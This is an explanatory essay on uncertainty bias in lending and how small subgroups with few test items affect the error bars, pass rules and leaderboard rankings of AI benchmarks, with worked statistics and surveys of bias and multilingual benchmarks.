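# Uncertainty bias and small subgroups in AI benchmarks

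## What is uncertainty bias?

Uncertainty bias is a disadvantage to a group that arises when a decision-maker has little data about the group and follows a rule that penalises uncertainty. In the usual example, a bank's algorithm estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. The estimates are less certain for groups with few past borrowers, so if the bank lends only when it is nearly sure applicants will repay, members of those groups get fewer loans, even if they repay as often as everyone else.

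Goodman and Flaxman (2016) coined the term "uncertainty bias" in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. The paper was mostly about the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union had just adopted and which restricts fully automated decisions about people. Goodman and Flaxman argued that deleting sensitive variables such as race from an algorithm's data often fails to prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information. They presented uncertainty bias as a further problem that deletion does not solve.

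The idea of uncertainty bias may also apply to AI benchmarks. People decide which AI systems to release, buy or trust partly based on test results, and the tests often have thousands of questions about large groups but only a few dozen about small ones. If having little data about a group can lead to its members being denied loans, having few test questions about the group might also harm them.

Goodman and Flaxman give two conditions, and the bias needs both. One group is underrepresented in the sample, so that predictions about it carry more uncertainty. And the algorithm is risk averse: other things equal, it favours decisions that rest on predictions with smaller confidence intervals. (A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, wide when the data are few and narrow when they are many.)

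### The loan simulation

Goodman and Flaxman demonstrated the effect with simulated loan applicants who all had the same true probability of repaying, 95%. They repeatedly generated datasets of 500 applicants, varying the share who were non-white. For each dataset, they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from the 500 records.

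The lending rule approved a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around that estimate was above 90%. White applicants got loans whatever the population mix, but non-white applicants got none as long as they made up less than 30% of the population. As their share approached half, their intervals shrank to the width of white applicants' intervals, and everybody got a loan.

The 30% is easy to reproduce by hand. Logistic regression works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale 95% sits at 2.94 and the 90% threshold at 2.20, so the lower arm of the interval has to be shorter than about 0.75. If group membership is the only predictor, the arm has length 1.96/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), where n is the number of records for the group. It drops below 0.75 at about 145 records, which is 29% of 500. The same formula gives the lower ends for other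 mixes, if exactly 95% of the people on record in each group repaid:

| Non-white records out of 500 | Lower end, non-white applicants | Lower end, white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.2% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| 250 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

A group's share of the population matters only because it affects how many records the group has. With 5,000 records instead of 500, a minority of 3% would qualify, and with a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, 34 records would be enough. The 30% figure therefore doesn't generalize, and since the lender is hypothetical, the simulation doesn't show how many real lenders use a rule like this. It does show that applying the same formula to groups that are in fact equal can lead to everyone in one group being refused.

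A group can be underrepresented even when the data is collected carefully. Historical discrimination or poor access to technology can keep a group out of the data, but Goodman and Flaxman point out in a footnote that a perfectly fair random sample has the same effect, because it contains each group in proportion to its size and so includes few people from small groups. (Public health researchers sometimes deliberately oversample minorities for this reason.) Real classifiers also divide people much more finely than by race, combining occupation, location, spending habits and so on, and rare combinations will have very few records even in a big dataset.

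### The condition that tends to drop out

A correct method should give more confident assessments where it has more data, so it should be more confident about a group of 450 than a group of 50. A popular summary of uncertainty bias mentions only this difference in confidence, which is the first condition for the bias. As a description of the problem, that summary is wrong, or at least incomplete.

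The harm comes from the rule that turns the estimate into a decision. A lender who went by the best estimate alone would see 95% for both groups in the simulation and lend to everyone. A lender who went by the *upper* end of the interval would, if anything, favour the small group. With 50 non-white records and a threshold of 97%, that rule approves every non-white applicant and refuses every white one. If the algorithm instead predicted fraud, and the bank froze an account only when the lower end of the interval passed some level, having less data would protect the small group. Whether uncertainty hurts or helps the small group therefore depends on which mistake the decision-maker is trying to avoid.

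Because uncertainty bias comes from both thin data and the rule applied to it, changing the rule can help as well as collecting more data, and is sometimes much cheaper.

The rule can also widen the gap in data between the groups. Goodman and Flaxman describe a feedback loop in what they call an active learning setting, where the system's own choices determine which new examples it gets. A small initial tilt towards the better represented group brings in more examples of that group, which widens the gap in certainty and strengthens the tilt. This can happen in lending because, as Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, a bank cannot know whether a loan it denied would have been repaid. A denied loan adds no repayment record, so the group that starts with 50 records stays at 50 while the other keeps growing.

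One way to break the loop is to use the upper end of the interval, at least for borderline cases, and accept occasional losses in exchange for information. Lee and colleagues describe such a rule and test a version of it on simulated lending over ten quarters. In the first quarter, the lender learns whether each applicant would have repaid. After that, it learns only from the loans it grants. The tested version gave some loans at random to applicants whose intervals straddled the threshold. When bias was built into the repayment data, this method did about as well as the plain one on both profit and fairness. The clear improvement came from another method, which counted the profit the lender forgoes by refusing applicants who would have repaid. The paper also discusses the legal problems of lending partly at random, since two similar applicants may get different answers.

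### An older version in economics

Economists had both ingredients some forty years before the term existed. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, asked why two groups of equally productive workers might get different pay in a competitive market. In their model an employer cannot see a worker's true ability, q. The employer sees a test score, y, which equals q plus a random error, u. The best estimate of ability is then a weighted average of the worker's own score and the average α of the worker's group:

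estimate = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which is 1 for a perfect test and close to 0 for a useless one. Aigner and Cain thought that tests were probably less reliable for Black workers than for white workers. They cited research in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades less well for Black students than for white students.

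On its own, this produces no difference in average pay between groups with the same average ability. High scorers in the less reliably tested group earn less than white workers with the same score, but low scorers earn more, and the two effects cancel. Average pay differs only when the employer dislikes risk. Aigner and Cain let the employer subtract a penalty proportional to the variance that remains after the test, so that a worker is worth the estimate minus k × Var(q) × (1 − γ). Suppose both groups have an average ability of 100 with a variance, Var(q), of 100, the test's reliability, γ, is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, and k is 0.1. The penalties are then 2 and 5, so a worker with an average score is worth 98 to the employer in the first group and 95 in the second.

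The labour market model is similar to the loan simulation, but the uncertainty comes from a different source. In the simulation, the lender has too few people on record, and more records fix the problem. In the labour market model, the test is noisy for each individual, so testing more workers with the same test would not change the penalty.

Aigner and Cain did not believe that this explained much of the actual pay gap. They put the gap at perhaps 10 to 30% between workers with the same years of schooling, which seemed to them far too large for a risk penalty. They argued that big firms can spread the risk over many workers, that the employers who mind risk least will bid up the wages of the underpaid group, and that a large penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. These are good objections, but they depend heavily on competition, which is absent when a single authority,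 such as a court or a regulator, makes the decision.

### Two effects that are easy to mistake for it

It is tempting to file uncertainty bias under "the algorithm works worse for minorities". That is a separate complaint, and often a justified one. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, list several cases, among them five commercial speech-recognition systems that had much higher word error rates for Black people than for white people. Those systems made more mistakes. In the loan simulation the algorithm makes no mistake of that kind: its best estimate for non-white applicants is around 95%, which is correct. The lender has the right number and declines to act on it. (Scarce training data can of course produce both problems at once, and from the outside a refused applicant has no way to tell which one it was.)

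The other effect has a similar name. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) shows that groups with lower average outcomes can suffer more wrongful refusals even when nobody is risk averse and the data are plentiful. In Reich's version of Aigner and Cain's model, a lender computes the best possible score from each applicant's finances, without using group membership. But because finances only partly reveal the ability to repay, and differ between groups on average, the score partly reflects the group average. For an applicant with true ability a, from a group with average μ, the expected score is (1 − γ)μ + γa.

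Two applicants may both have an ability of 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. If their finances capture half of the variation in ability, their expected scores are 65 and 60. A single cutoff will then reject a larger share of the creditworthy people in the group with the lower average. Reich also found this pattern in US census survey data, using a model that predicted from assets, debts and income alone whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Among people who did pay, the model was less likely to classify those with no more than a high-school degree as creditworthy than those with more education.

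A thought experiment separates the two effects. If both groups have the same average, Reich's effect disappears but Goodman and Flaxman's uncertainty bias remains. If the averages differ, but the lender goes by the best estimate instead of being cautious and has data on millions of people, uncertainty bias disappears and Reich's effect remains. The remedy for uncertainty bias is more records from the group or a different rule. The remedy for Reich's effect is better information about each applicant, which Reich calls "affirmative information", or a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

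### Caution with a human in the loop

In many current systems an algorithm advises and a person decides, so the cautious rule takes another form. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines two safeguards under UK law. With "selective abstention", the system hides a prediction from the decision-maker if its uncertainty passes a threshold. With "selective friction", it shows the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag. The threshold is the same for everybody, but if uncertain predictions are more common for underrepresented groups, as several studies cited in the paper suggest, abstention sends a larger share of their members to manual review, which is slower and varies with the officer.

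Sargeant and colleagues conclude that this would probably not count as direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, since uncertainty is too loose a proxy for race or sex. It could well count as indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and that the decision-maker cannot justify as proportionate. They think the warning flag is legally safer than hiding the prediction, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether flags lead to better decisions. Their two case studies, on consumer credit and reoffending risk, use hypothetical models, so the paper offers legal analysis and no new measurement of harm.

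They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which does not reflect how much data a prediction is based on. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives even odds. A prediction of 95% has an entropy of 0.29 whether it is based on 50 records or 5,000. Any entropy threshold would therefore treat the applicants whom Goodman and Flaxman's lender refused the same as those it accepted. Such a threshold picks out people whose predicted probabilities are near 50%, perhaps because their credit histories are patchy. These people may overlap with the people about whom there are few records, but the two groups are different, and "the model is uncertain about them" could describe either.

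### Benchmarks, subgroups and error bars

The same statistics apply when the candidate being assessed is an AI system. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and an *item* is one question, prompt or task. A *subgroup* is the part of a benchmark that concerns one group of people, such as the items in one language. *Disaggregated evaluation* means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup.

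Barocas and colleagues illustrate the point of disaggregating results by group with a dataset of 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets all of A right and all of B wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, which hides its total failure on group B. In the best-known real case, the Gender Shades study found that commercial programs that classify faces by gender had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Reporting results only by gender and only by skin tone would therefore have understated the problem.

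In the example with 100 data points, the failure is so complete that it is obvious without statistics. Suppose instead that the system gets 81 of the 90 right for group A and 8 of the 10 right for group B. The scores are 90% and 80%, an apparent gap of ten points that one more correct answer for group B would have closed.

A benchmark score is "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity", according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. People who want to know how well a system answers medical questions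 in Swahili usually care about generalized accuracy. For them, the benchmark's questions are a sample, and the score is an estimate based on it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds the arithmetic on that assumption. Treat the n items as independent random draws from a large unseen pool, each scored right or wrong, and let p be the share that the system gets right. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which the score would vary from one such draw of items to the next:

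standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, it would contain the true value 95% of the time. The textbook version, the *Wald interval*, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of the area under a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals actually contain the true value. If a method's stated level is 95% but its coverage is 80%, its results look more certain than they are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, asks evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or something equivalent.

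The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and a Wald interval of plus or minus 1.9 points, from about 88% to 92%. The same score on 20 items has a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval of plus or minus 13 points, from about 77% to 103%. If the lower end had to exceed 85%, the system would pass on the 1,000 items and fail on the 20, despite scoring the same on both. No system can score above 100%, so the upper end of the 20-item interval also shows that the normal approximation is unreliable with so few items.

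## Does uncertainty bias carry over to AI benchmarks?

One of the two conditions for uncertainty bias carries over to benchmarks. Small groups can be just as underrepresented in a benchmark as in a bank's records, and the error bars widen in the same way. The other condition, risk aversion, depends on how people turn scores into decisions, and some of the most natural ways of doing that involve no risk aversion. In those cases, a shortage of test items tends to let a system pass even though it works badly for the small group, which is the opposite of the shortage's effect in the loan simulation.

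A benchmark with 1,000 items in English and 20 in Swahili clearly meets the first of Goodman and Flaxman's conditions, underrepresentation. But a lending algorithm learns from the scarce data, while a benchmark's items are used to test a system that has already learned from other data.

Groups with few test items may well have little training data too. A language with few test items often has little text online, so the system probably had less of it to learn from and may be worse in that language. If so, benchmarks have the fewest test items for the groups where the system has the most problems.

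A benchmark also leads to a decision about a system rather than an applicant, so it affects the group only indirectly. A lender's refusal harms any applicant who would have repaid. Refusing a system harms the group if the system is good, but protects them if it is bad.

Risk aversion is harder to carry over because a benchmark has a scoring rule but no decision rule, so someone has to add one. Suppose a regulator or a company's release team sets a pass mark of 90%. The benchmark has 1,000 items for a large group and 20 for a small group, and the system gets 950 of the 1,000 right.

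### What the average hides

The most lenient option is to apply the pass mark to the benchmark as a whole. The small group's 20 items are about 2% of the total. If the system gets 50% of them right instead of 95%, the overall score falls by 2% of 45 points, or 0.9 points, from 95.0% to 94.1%. That drop is smaller than the overall score's margin of error, which is about 1.3 points either way, so nobody would notice it.

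The system could get all 20 items wrong and still score 93.1%. If it scored 95% on everything else, it could fail every item about a group that makes up 5% of the benchmark and still pass.

A common repair is to average over groups instead of items, so that each group counts equally. With two groups this works well: scores of 95% and 50% average to 72.5%, and the system fails. But the repair gets weaker as the number of groups grows. In a benchmark with 50 languages, each language has 2% of the weight, and a fall from 95% to 50% in one of them moves the average by 0.9 points again. (Equal weights also make the average noisier, since a language with 20 items now counts as much as one with 1,000.)

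So somebody has to look at the small group's score by itself, and then decide what to make of 20 items.

### Three rules for reading 20 items

The simplest rule, which we can call the score rule, treats the small group's score like any other and passes a system that scores 90% or more. On 20 items, that means at least 18 right. A system whose true accuracy for the small group is 85% should fail, but its chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 right are 22.9%, 13.7% and 3.9%, so it passes about 40% of the time. With 1,000 items, the same system would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts.

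The score rule doesn't account for uncertainty, so it isn't risk averse. Noise will also make a system with a true rate of 95% fail about 8% of the time, but that is a much smaller problem than a 40% chance of passing a system that should fail.

A tester with some statistical training might prefer an alarm rule, and act only if the small group does *significantly* worse than the large one. This usually means a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. Suppose the system gets 17 of the 20 items right, or 85%, which is ten points below the large group and five below the pass mark. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so there is no alarm.

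(The textbook large-sample test gives 0.046 for the same figures and would have raised the alarm. It relies on a normal approximation, which is unsafe here, because equal rates would produce only about one wrong answer in the 20.)

Fisher's test flags a gap when the system gets 16 or fewer answers right. A system with a true rate of 85% gets 17 or more right about 65% of the time, so the tester misses a real ten-point gap that often. If the small group had only five items, it would take two wrong answers to flag a gap, and the tester would miss the same ten-point gap 84% of the time. A developer who would rather not find a gap therefore has a reason to write very few items.

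The alarm rule is misleading because people who apply it tend to report that they "found no significant difference between groups", which sounds like evidence of equal performance. With 20 items, that result is barely evidence of anything. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) warns against calling a classifier either biased or unbiased on so little data.

The third option copies the lender. Under this lower-end rule, the system passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 90%. The Wilson interval is a sensible choice for this, since it stays reliable when items are few or the score is near 100%. For a perfect score on n items, its lower end simplifies to

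lower end = n/(n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. With n = 20 this is 83.9%. The small group cannot pass, whatever the system does. The lower end first reaches 90% at 35 items, and then only if the system gets every one of them right, which a system with a true rate of 95% manages about 17% of the time. With one wrong answer, it takes 53 items. The large group, with 950 out of 1,000, has a lower end of 93.5% and passes easily.

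If the small group also scored 95%, it would need about 140 items to pass. That is close to the 150 records (30% of 500) that a group needed in the loan simulation, because both cases use the same threshold and true rate.

The table gives each rule's chance of passing a system on the small group's 20 items, when the large group has scored 950 out of 1,000:

| Rule | The system passes if | True rate 95% | True rate 85% |
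|---|---|---|---|
| Score rule | it gets 18 or more right | 92% | 40% |
| Alarm rule | it gets 17 or more right | 98% | 65% |
| Lower-end rule | (impossible with 20 items) | 0% | 0% |

The three rules give different results only when data are scarce. If the small group also had 1,000 items, all three would pass the first system and fail the second more than 99% of the time.

Only the lower-end rule reproduces what Goodman and Flaxman found. It shuts out the small group because there are too few items about that group, even though the system works equally well for both groups. Under the score rule and the alarm rule, a system that works for the small group will nearly always pass, but one that doesn't will often pass too.

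### Who has to prove what

Until someone shows otherwise, the default under the alarm rule is that the system treats the groups alike, while the default under the lower-end rule is that it isn't good enough. The choice of default hardly affects the result when there is plenty of data, but almost entirely determines it when there are only 20 items.

Statisticians have standard methods for reversing the presumption. In a *non-inferiority test*, the tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable gap, say five points. The hypothesis to reject is that the small group's true rate is at least five points lower than the large group's. To test it, the tester calculates a confidence interval for the difference (small group minus large group) and checks whether its lower end is above −5 points.

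An *equivalence test* also guards against a gap in the other direction, so the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5. It usually uses a 90% interval, because it amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Drug regulators use equivalence tests for generic medicines, where too much of the drug in the blood is as much of a problem as too little. For most benchmarks the one-sided version seems the better fit, since doing better for a small group isn't a problem if the worry is that a system serves that group badly.

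For the score of 17 out of 20, the interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to roughly 30 points in the large group's favour. An ordinary test therefore finds no significant gap, and a non-inferiority test does not find that the gap is small. These results don't contradict each other, because twenty items are too few to tell. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 leaves room for a gap of about 11 points, from 95% down to 83.9%.

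The lower-end rule amounts to a non-inferiority test. If the tester treats the large group's 95% as exact, showing that the small group is less than five points behind is the same as showing that its true rate is above 90%. So the rule is less odd than the loan simulation may make it look. It did only harm there because every simulated applicant was a good risk.

Much depends on the margin. With a margin of 15 points, a perfect score on the 20 items would be enough, though 19 out of 20 would not. But a 15-point gap is a lot to accept, and a tester who picks the margin after seeing the results will tend to pick one that the system meets. The tester should set it beforehand, based on how much harm a gap of that size would do.

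The same arithmetic applies to safety tests if a "right" answer means a harmless one. A system that gives no harmful answers to 20 prompts in some language could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as 16%, yet this result would look excellent under the alarm rule.

### Who pays for the missing items

Under the score rule and the alarm rule, the small group carries most of the risk. The developer releases the system, and if it works badly for the group, its members find out by using it. They may also find it hard to complain, since the developer can point to a test the system passed.

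The lower-end rule first burdens the developer, who has to pay for more items or give up that part of the market. If the developer gives it up, the group does not get the system. Like the uncertainty thresholds that Sargeant and colleagues examine, the rule uses the same number for everyone but can be much harder on some groups than on others.

The rule for releasing the system also matters. If the system must pass for every group before anyone gets it, the large group has to wait too. The delay then affects more people, perhaps too many, but it gives the developer a strong reason to write the missing items. If each group gets the system as soon as its own result is good enough, a developer may never write the missing items for a language with few customers.

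There is a serious objection to the lower-end rule. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in both languages, and speakers of the smaller language have few doctors and no comparable alternative. Withholding the chatbot from them because the test had only 20 questions in their language would be the original form of uncertainty bias, applied to patients instead of borrowers.

The reply is that more items can fix this, and a tester can get them much more easily than a lender can. A lender never finds out whether the loans it refused would have been repaid, but a tester can write another 120 questions and put them to the chatbot before anyone makes a decision. With 140 items in total, a chatbot with a true rate of 95% would pass about 60% of the time, and with 300 items it would pass nearly 90% of the time. A tester can therefore treat a failure under the lower-end rule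 as a reason to test more instead of a reason to reject the chatbot.

The strength of this reply depends on how much test items cost. It seems decisive for a widely spoken language that benchmark builders have merely neglected. It is weaker for a language in which few people can write and check medical questions, or for a narrow intersectional subgroup. In those cases, it makes sense to ask what people would use instead. If the alternative is a search engine that gives a correct answer half the time, a lower end of 84% might be good enough, and it makes more sense to reconsider the 90% pass mark.

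The lower-end rule seems the better default where mistakes do serious harm, as long as failing it leads to more testing rather than a final refusal. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, the score rule is probably fine. The alarm rule is hard to defend as a test for release in either case, because a bad system is more likely to pass when it is tested less, but it is useful for picking out gaps for further study.

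### How a public leaderboard handles overlapping intervals

Most people who choose between AI systems look at a ranking instead of setting a pass mark. Some rankings have separate tables by language. The best known of these belongs to Arena, formerly LMArena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores determines how often the higher one should win. The confidence intervals narrow as votes accumulate, just as they do with more test items.

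Arena used to let models share a rank. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed several models in first place at once. In November 2025 LMArena published a new ranking method. Each model now has a raw rank, which is simply its position by score, with no ties. Next to it stands a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

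best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

Rank spreads are much wider in categories with few votes. The French table in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), dated 21 December, covered 178 models with 52,096 votes. A Baidu model ranked first with a score of 1503, plus or minus 47, from only 179 votes. (On the usual scale for such ratings, a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.) Its rank spread ran from 1 to 38, and 27 models had spreads that included first place. In the table for all languages in late 2026, where the leading models had thousands of votes each, only three models had spreads that included first place.

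Having few votes can even make a model look better, if we judge it by the best rank it might have. In the French table, an OpenAI model in 38th place had a score of 1425 from 121 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 86. Another OpenAI model, in 22nd place, had a score of 1445 from 907 votes and a rank spread of 2 to 54. On these figures, only the lower-scoring model of the two might have been the best in French, because it had fewer votes.

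German was similar. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026), dated 12 January, the German table had 108,776 votes, but the second-place model had only 167 of them and a spread of 1 to 24. But not every non-English language is short of votes. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted over a million votes in its Russian table, about 11% of the 9.2 million across all languages.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. This minimum doesn't seem to apply to each language separately. In the French table from the previous December, only 17 of the 178 models had 1,000 French votes.

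The rank spreads reflect real uncertainty, but if anything they are too wide. Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. For two independent scores with equally wide 95% intervals, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. Direct comparisons with the leaders could therefore rule out some of the 27 French models as the best.

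Readers can use the table in ways that resemble the rules for the 20 items. Someone who looks only at the raw rank is using the score rule, which in French meant picking a winner based on 179 votes. The earlier practice of sharing ranks avoided this, but if every model that might be first had shared first place, a French speaker would have had 27 winners to choose from. Unlike raw ranks, shared ranks don't mislead readers, but neither helps them much.

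LLM Stats, a smaller leaderboard site, calculates a mean and a standard deviation for each model's skill and publishes only the mean minus three standard deviations, so that a model cannot rise to the top on a short lucky streak. If two models have the same mean of 1500 but standard deviations of 10 and 30, their published scores are 1470 and 1410.

Something similar would happen in the French table if Arena ranked models by the lower ends of their intervals. The Baidu model would drop to third, behind two Google models with 425 and 1,111 votes. That would be a kind of uncertainty bias against models with few votes, many of them new, but not against French speakers. Under any of these methods, French speakers get a less reliable guide to which model is best for them than people who can use the table for all languages. That table may not reflect how well the models write French.

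More votes would help, just as more items would help a small subgroup. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in March Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. In May it began to count the resulting votes, which narrowed the intervals. But the new votes came from longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and they contained two biases that Arena hadn't seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena had to add a correction for each bias to its scoring model.

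## How many test items do small groups get in current benchmarks?

Depending on the benchmark, a small group may get thousands of test items, a few dozen, or none. The benchmark with 20 Swahili items was a made-up example, but some real benchmarks have groups close to that size.

Three well-known benchmarks test for demographic bias. WinoBias, introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), tests programs that work out who a pronoun refers to. A biased program does better when the answer fits a gender stereotype, such as a female nurse. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe, and measures how often a language model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) consists of multiple-choice questions about two people from different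 groups, often with too little information to answer, to test whether models fall back on stereotypes.

Other benchmarks compare languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) translates an exam-style knowledge test into 41 languages. MultiJail, from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), tests how models respond to harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of the same behavior, also in ten languages, that national AI safety institutes ran in 2025. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tests responses to harmful requests in four West African languages.

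The table also includes FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and LiveBench (a general test with regularly updated tasks). Their counts come from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The last column shows 1.96 standard errors at a score of 80%, treating the items as independent. It is only a rough guide for the smallest groups.

| Benchmark | Year | Total items | Smallest group or category | Items in it | Margin of error at 80% |
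|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 2018 | 3,160 | Sentences with female pronouns (half of the total) | 1,580 | ±2 points |
| CrowS-Pairs | 2020 | 1,508 | Disability | 60 | ±10 points |
| BBQ | 2021 | 58,492 | Sexual orientation | 864 | ±3 points |
| MultiJail | 2023 | 3,150 | Each of 10 languages | 315 | ±4 points |
| Global-MMLU | 2024 | 589,764 | Each of 42 languages | 14,042 | ±0.7 points |
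| FrontierMath | 2024 | about 300 | Smallest of 23 categories | under 3 | (too few to say) |
| Joint test by national institutes | 2025 | over 6,000 | Cantonese | 148 | ±6 points |
| LiveBench | 2025 | (changes with updates) | Average task | about 55 | ±11 points |
| LSR | 2026 | 70 | Each of 5 languages | 14 | ±21 points |

### Tests of demographic bias

Even a large group can have few test items. Zhao and colleagues found that in OntoNotes, a collection of texts that developers used to train and test pronoun programs, more than 80% of the people and characters with gendered pronouns were male. Selecting documents with more women would have left too few examples for a test, so they compared programs' results on the original texts and on a copy with the genders swapped. For WinoBias they wrote new sentences, each in a male and a female version. The benchmark therefore covers "he" and "she"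 equally, but *WinoPron* (2024) points out that it covers no other pronouns, so it has no items for people who go by "they".

WinoBias reports significance tests but no intervals. On the harder of its two sentence types, a neural program scored 76.0 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't. The gap fell to 1.1 points on that type and 2.1 on the other after the program was retrained on the original data plus a gender-swapped copy, using less biased word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the program). Neither gap was significant, and the paper concluded that the program now passed. This conclusion follows the alarm rule, though the paper notes in a footnote that the test can show that a system is biased but may not show that it is free of bias.

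In 2020 Ethayarajh found that it would take 11,903 sentences to say with 95% confidence that a program with a measured gap of five points is biased. That is 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset of its kind. With the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, the measured gap had to be at least 9.75 points to reach the same confidence.

These figures come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one without assuming a bell curve. If half of the sentences fit the stereotype, the required number is

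n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln(40) / δ²

where δ is the measured gap (0.05 here) and σ² is the variance of each sentence's contribution to it. Ethayarajh set σ² to its maximum, 4. But in this set-up σ² is roughly four times the program's error rate, so a value of 4 describes a program that gets every sentence wrong. For a program that is right 80% of the time, σ² is about 0.8 and the formula gives about 2,460 sentences, which is fewer than WinoBias has.

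So the famous 3.8 is a worst case. Ethayarajh's own trial also suggests that the method is too cautious: its 95% intervals contained the true value every time, even with only 100 examples. The broader point survives for small gaps. For the same program, confirming a gap of two points would take about 15,000 sentences by this method. (Less cautious methods can do better. Zhao and colleagues' test flagged a gap of 1.9 points in another program.)

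BBQ, which appeared a year later, has nearly five times Ethayarajh's 11,903. The growth was uneven. Sexual orientation has 864 examples and religion 1,200, while race has 6,880. The two intersectional categories, race by gender and race by socio-economic status, are the largest of all and make up 46% of the benchmark. That isn't because anyone wrote more material for them. Parrish and colleagues generated the examples from templates, and each intersectional template needs three kinds of comparison. (Since most categories rest on only 25 templates, their examples also carry less information than the counts suggest.)

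A category can also contain several groups. The 1,200 examples on religion are spread over 11 labels, among them Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist. The race category has no examples aimed at South Asian people, because the method for choosing typical names didn't suit this group.

Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero on 25 templates doesn't prove a model unbiased. When they asked a model whose room was sloppy, it chose the obese student 80% of the time, though the text gave no clue. They note that this result comes from a single template with 72 examples and could be noisy.

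CrowS-Pairs is much smaller, and its counts depend on what people chose to write. Nangia and colleagues paid crowdworkers a one-dollar bonus for every four examples that covered four different kinds of bias, and found in pilots that the bonus was essential for filling all the categories. The dataset still has 516 pairs on race and only 60 on disability. Each pair has a single category label, so a stereotype about Black women counts under race or gender, but not both.

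The ideal score on CrowS-Pairs is 50%, which means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 58.1% on race and 61.7% on disability. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the Wilson intervals for these scores run from 54% to 62% for race and from 49% to 73% for disability. BERT looks more biased on disability, but only the interval for race excludes 50%.

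Nangia and colleagues concluded that all three models they tested were biased in all nine categories. By the same calculation, 25 of the 27 scores have intervals entirely above 50%, so their conclusion was mostly right. The two exceptions are BERT's scores on disability and on age, a category with 87 pairs.

Later datasets have not filled most of the gaps. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected 16 of 137 candidate datasets for close study. They found that most fairness datasets cover only English and call for more work on other languages and on combinations of attributes.

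### Tests of ability in many languages

Global-MMLU has the same 14,042 questions in every language because they are all translated from MMLU, an English test. The sampling error of a score in any single language is very small with that many questions.

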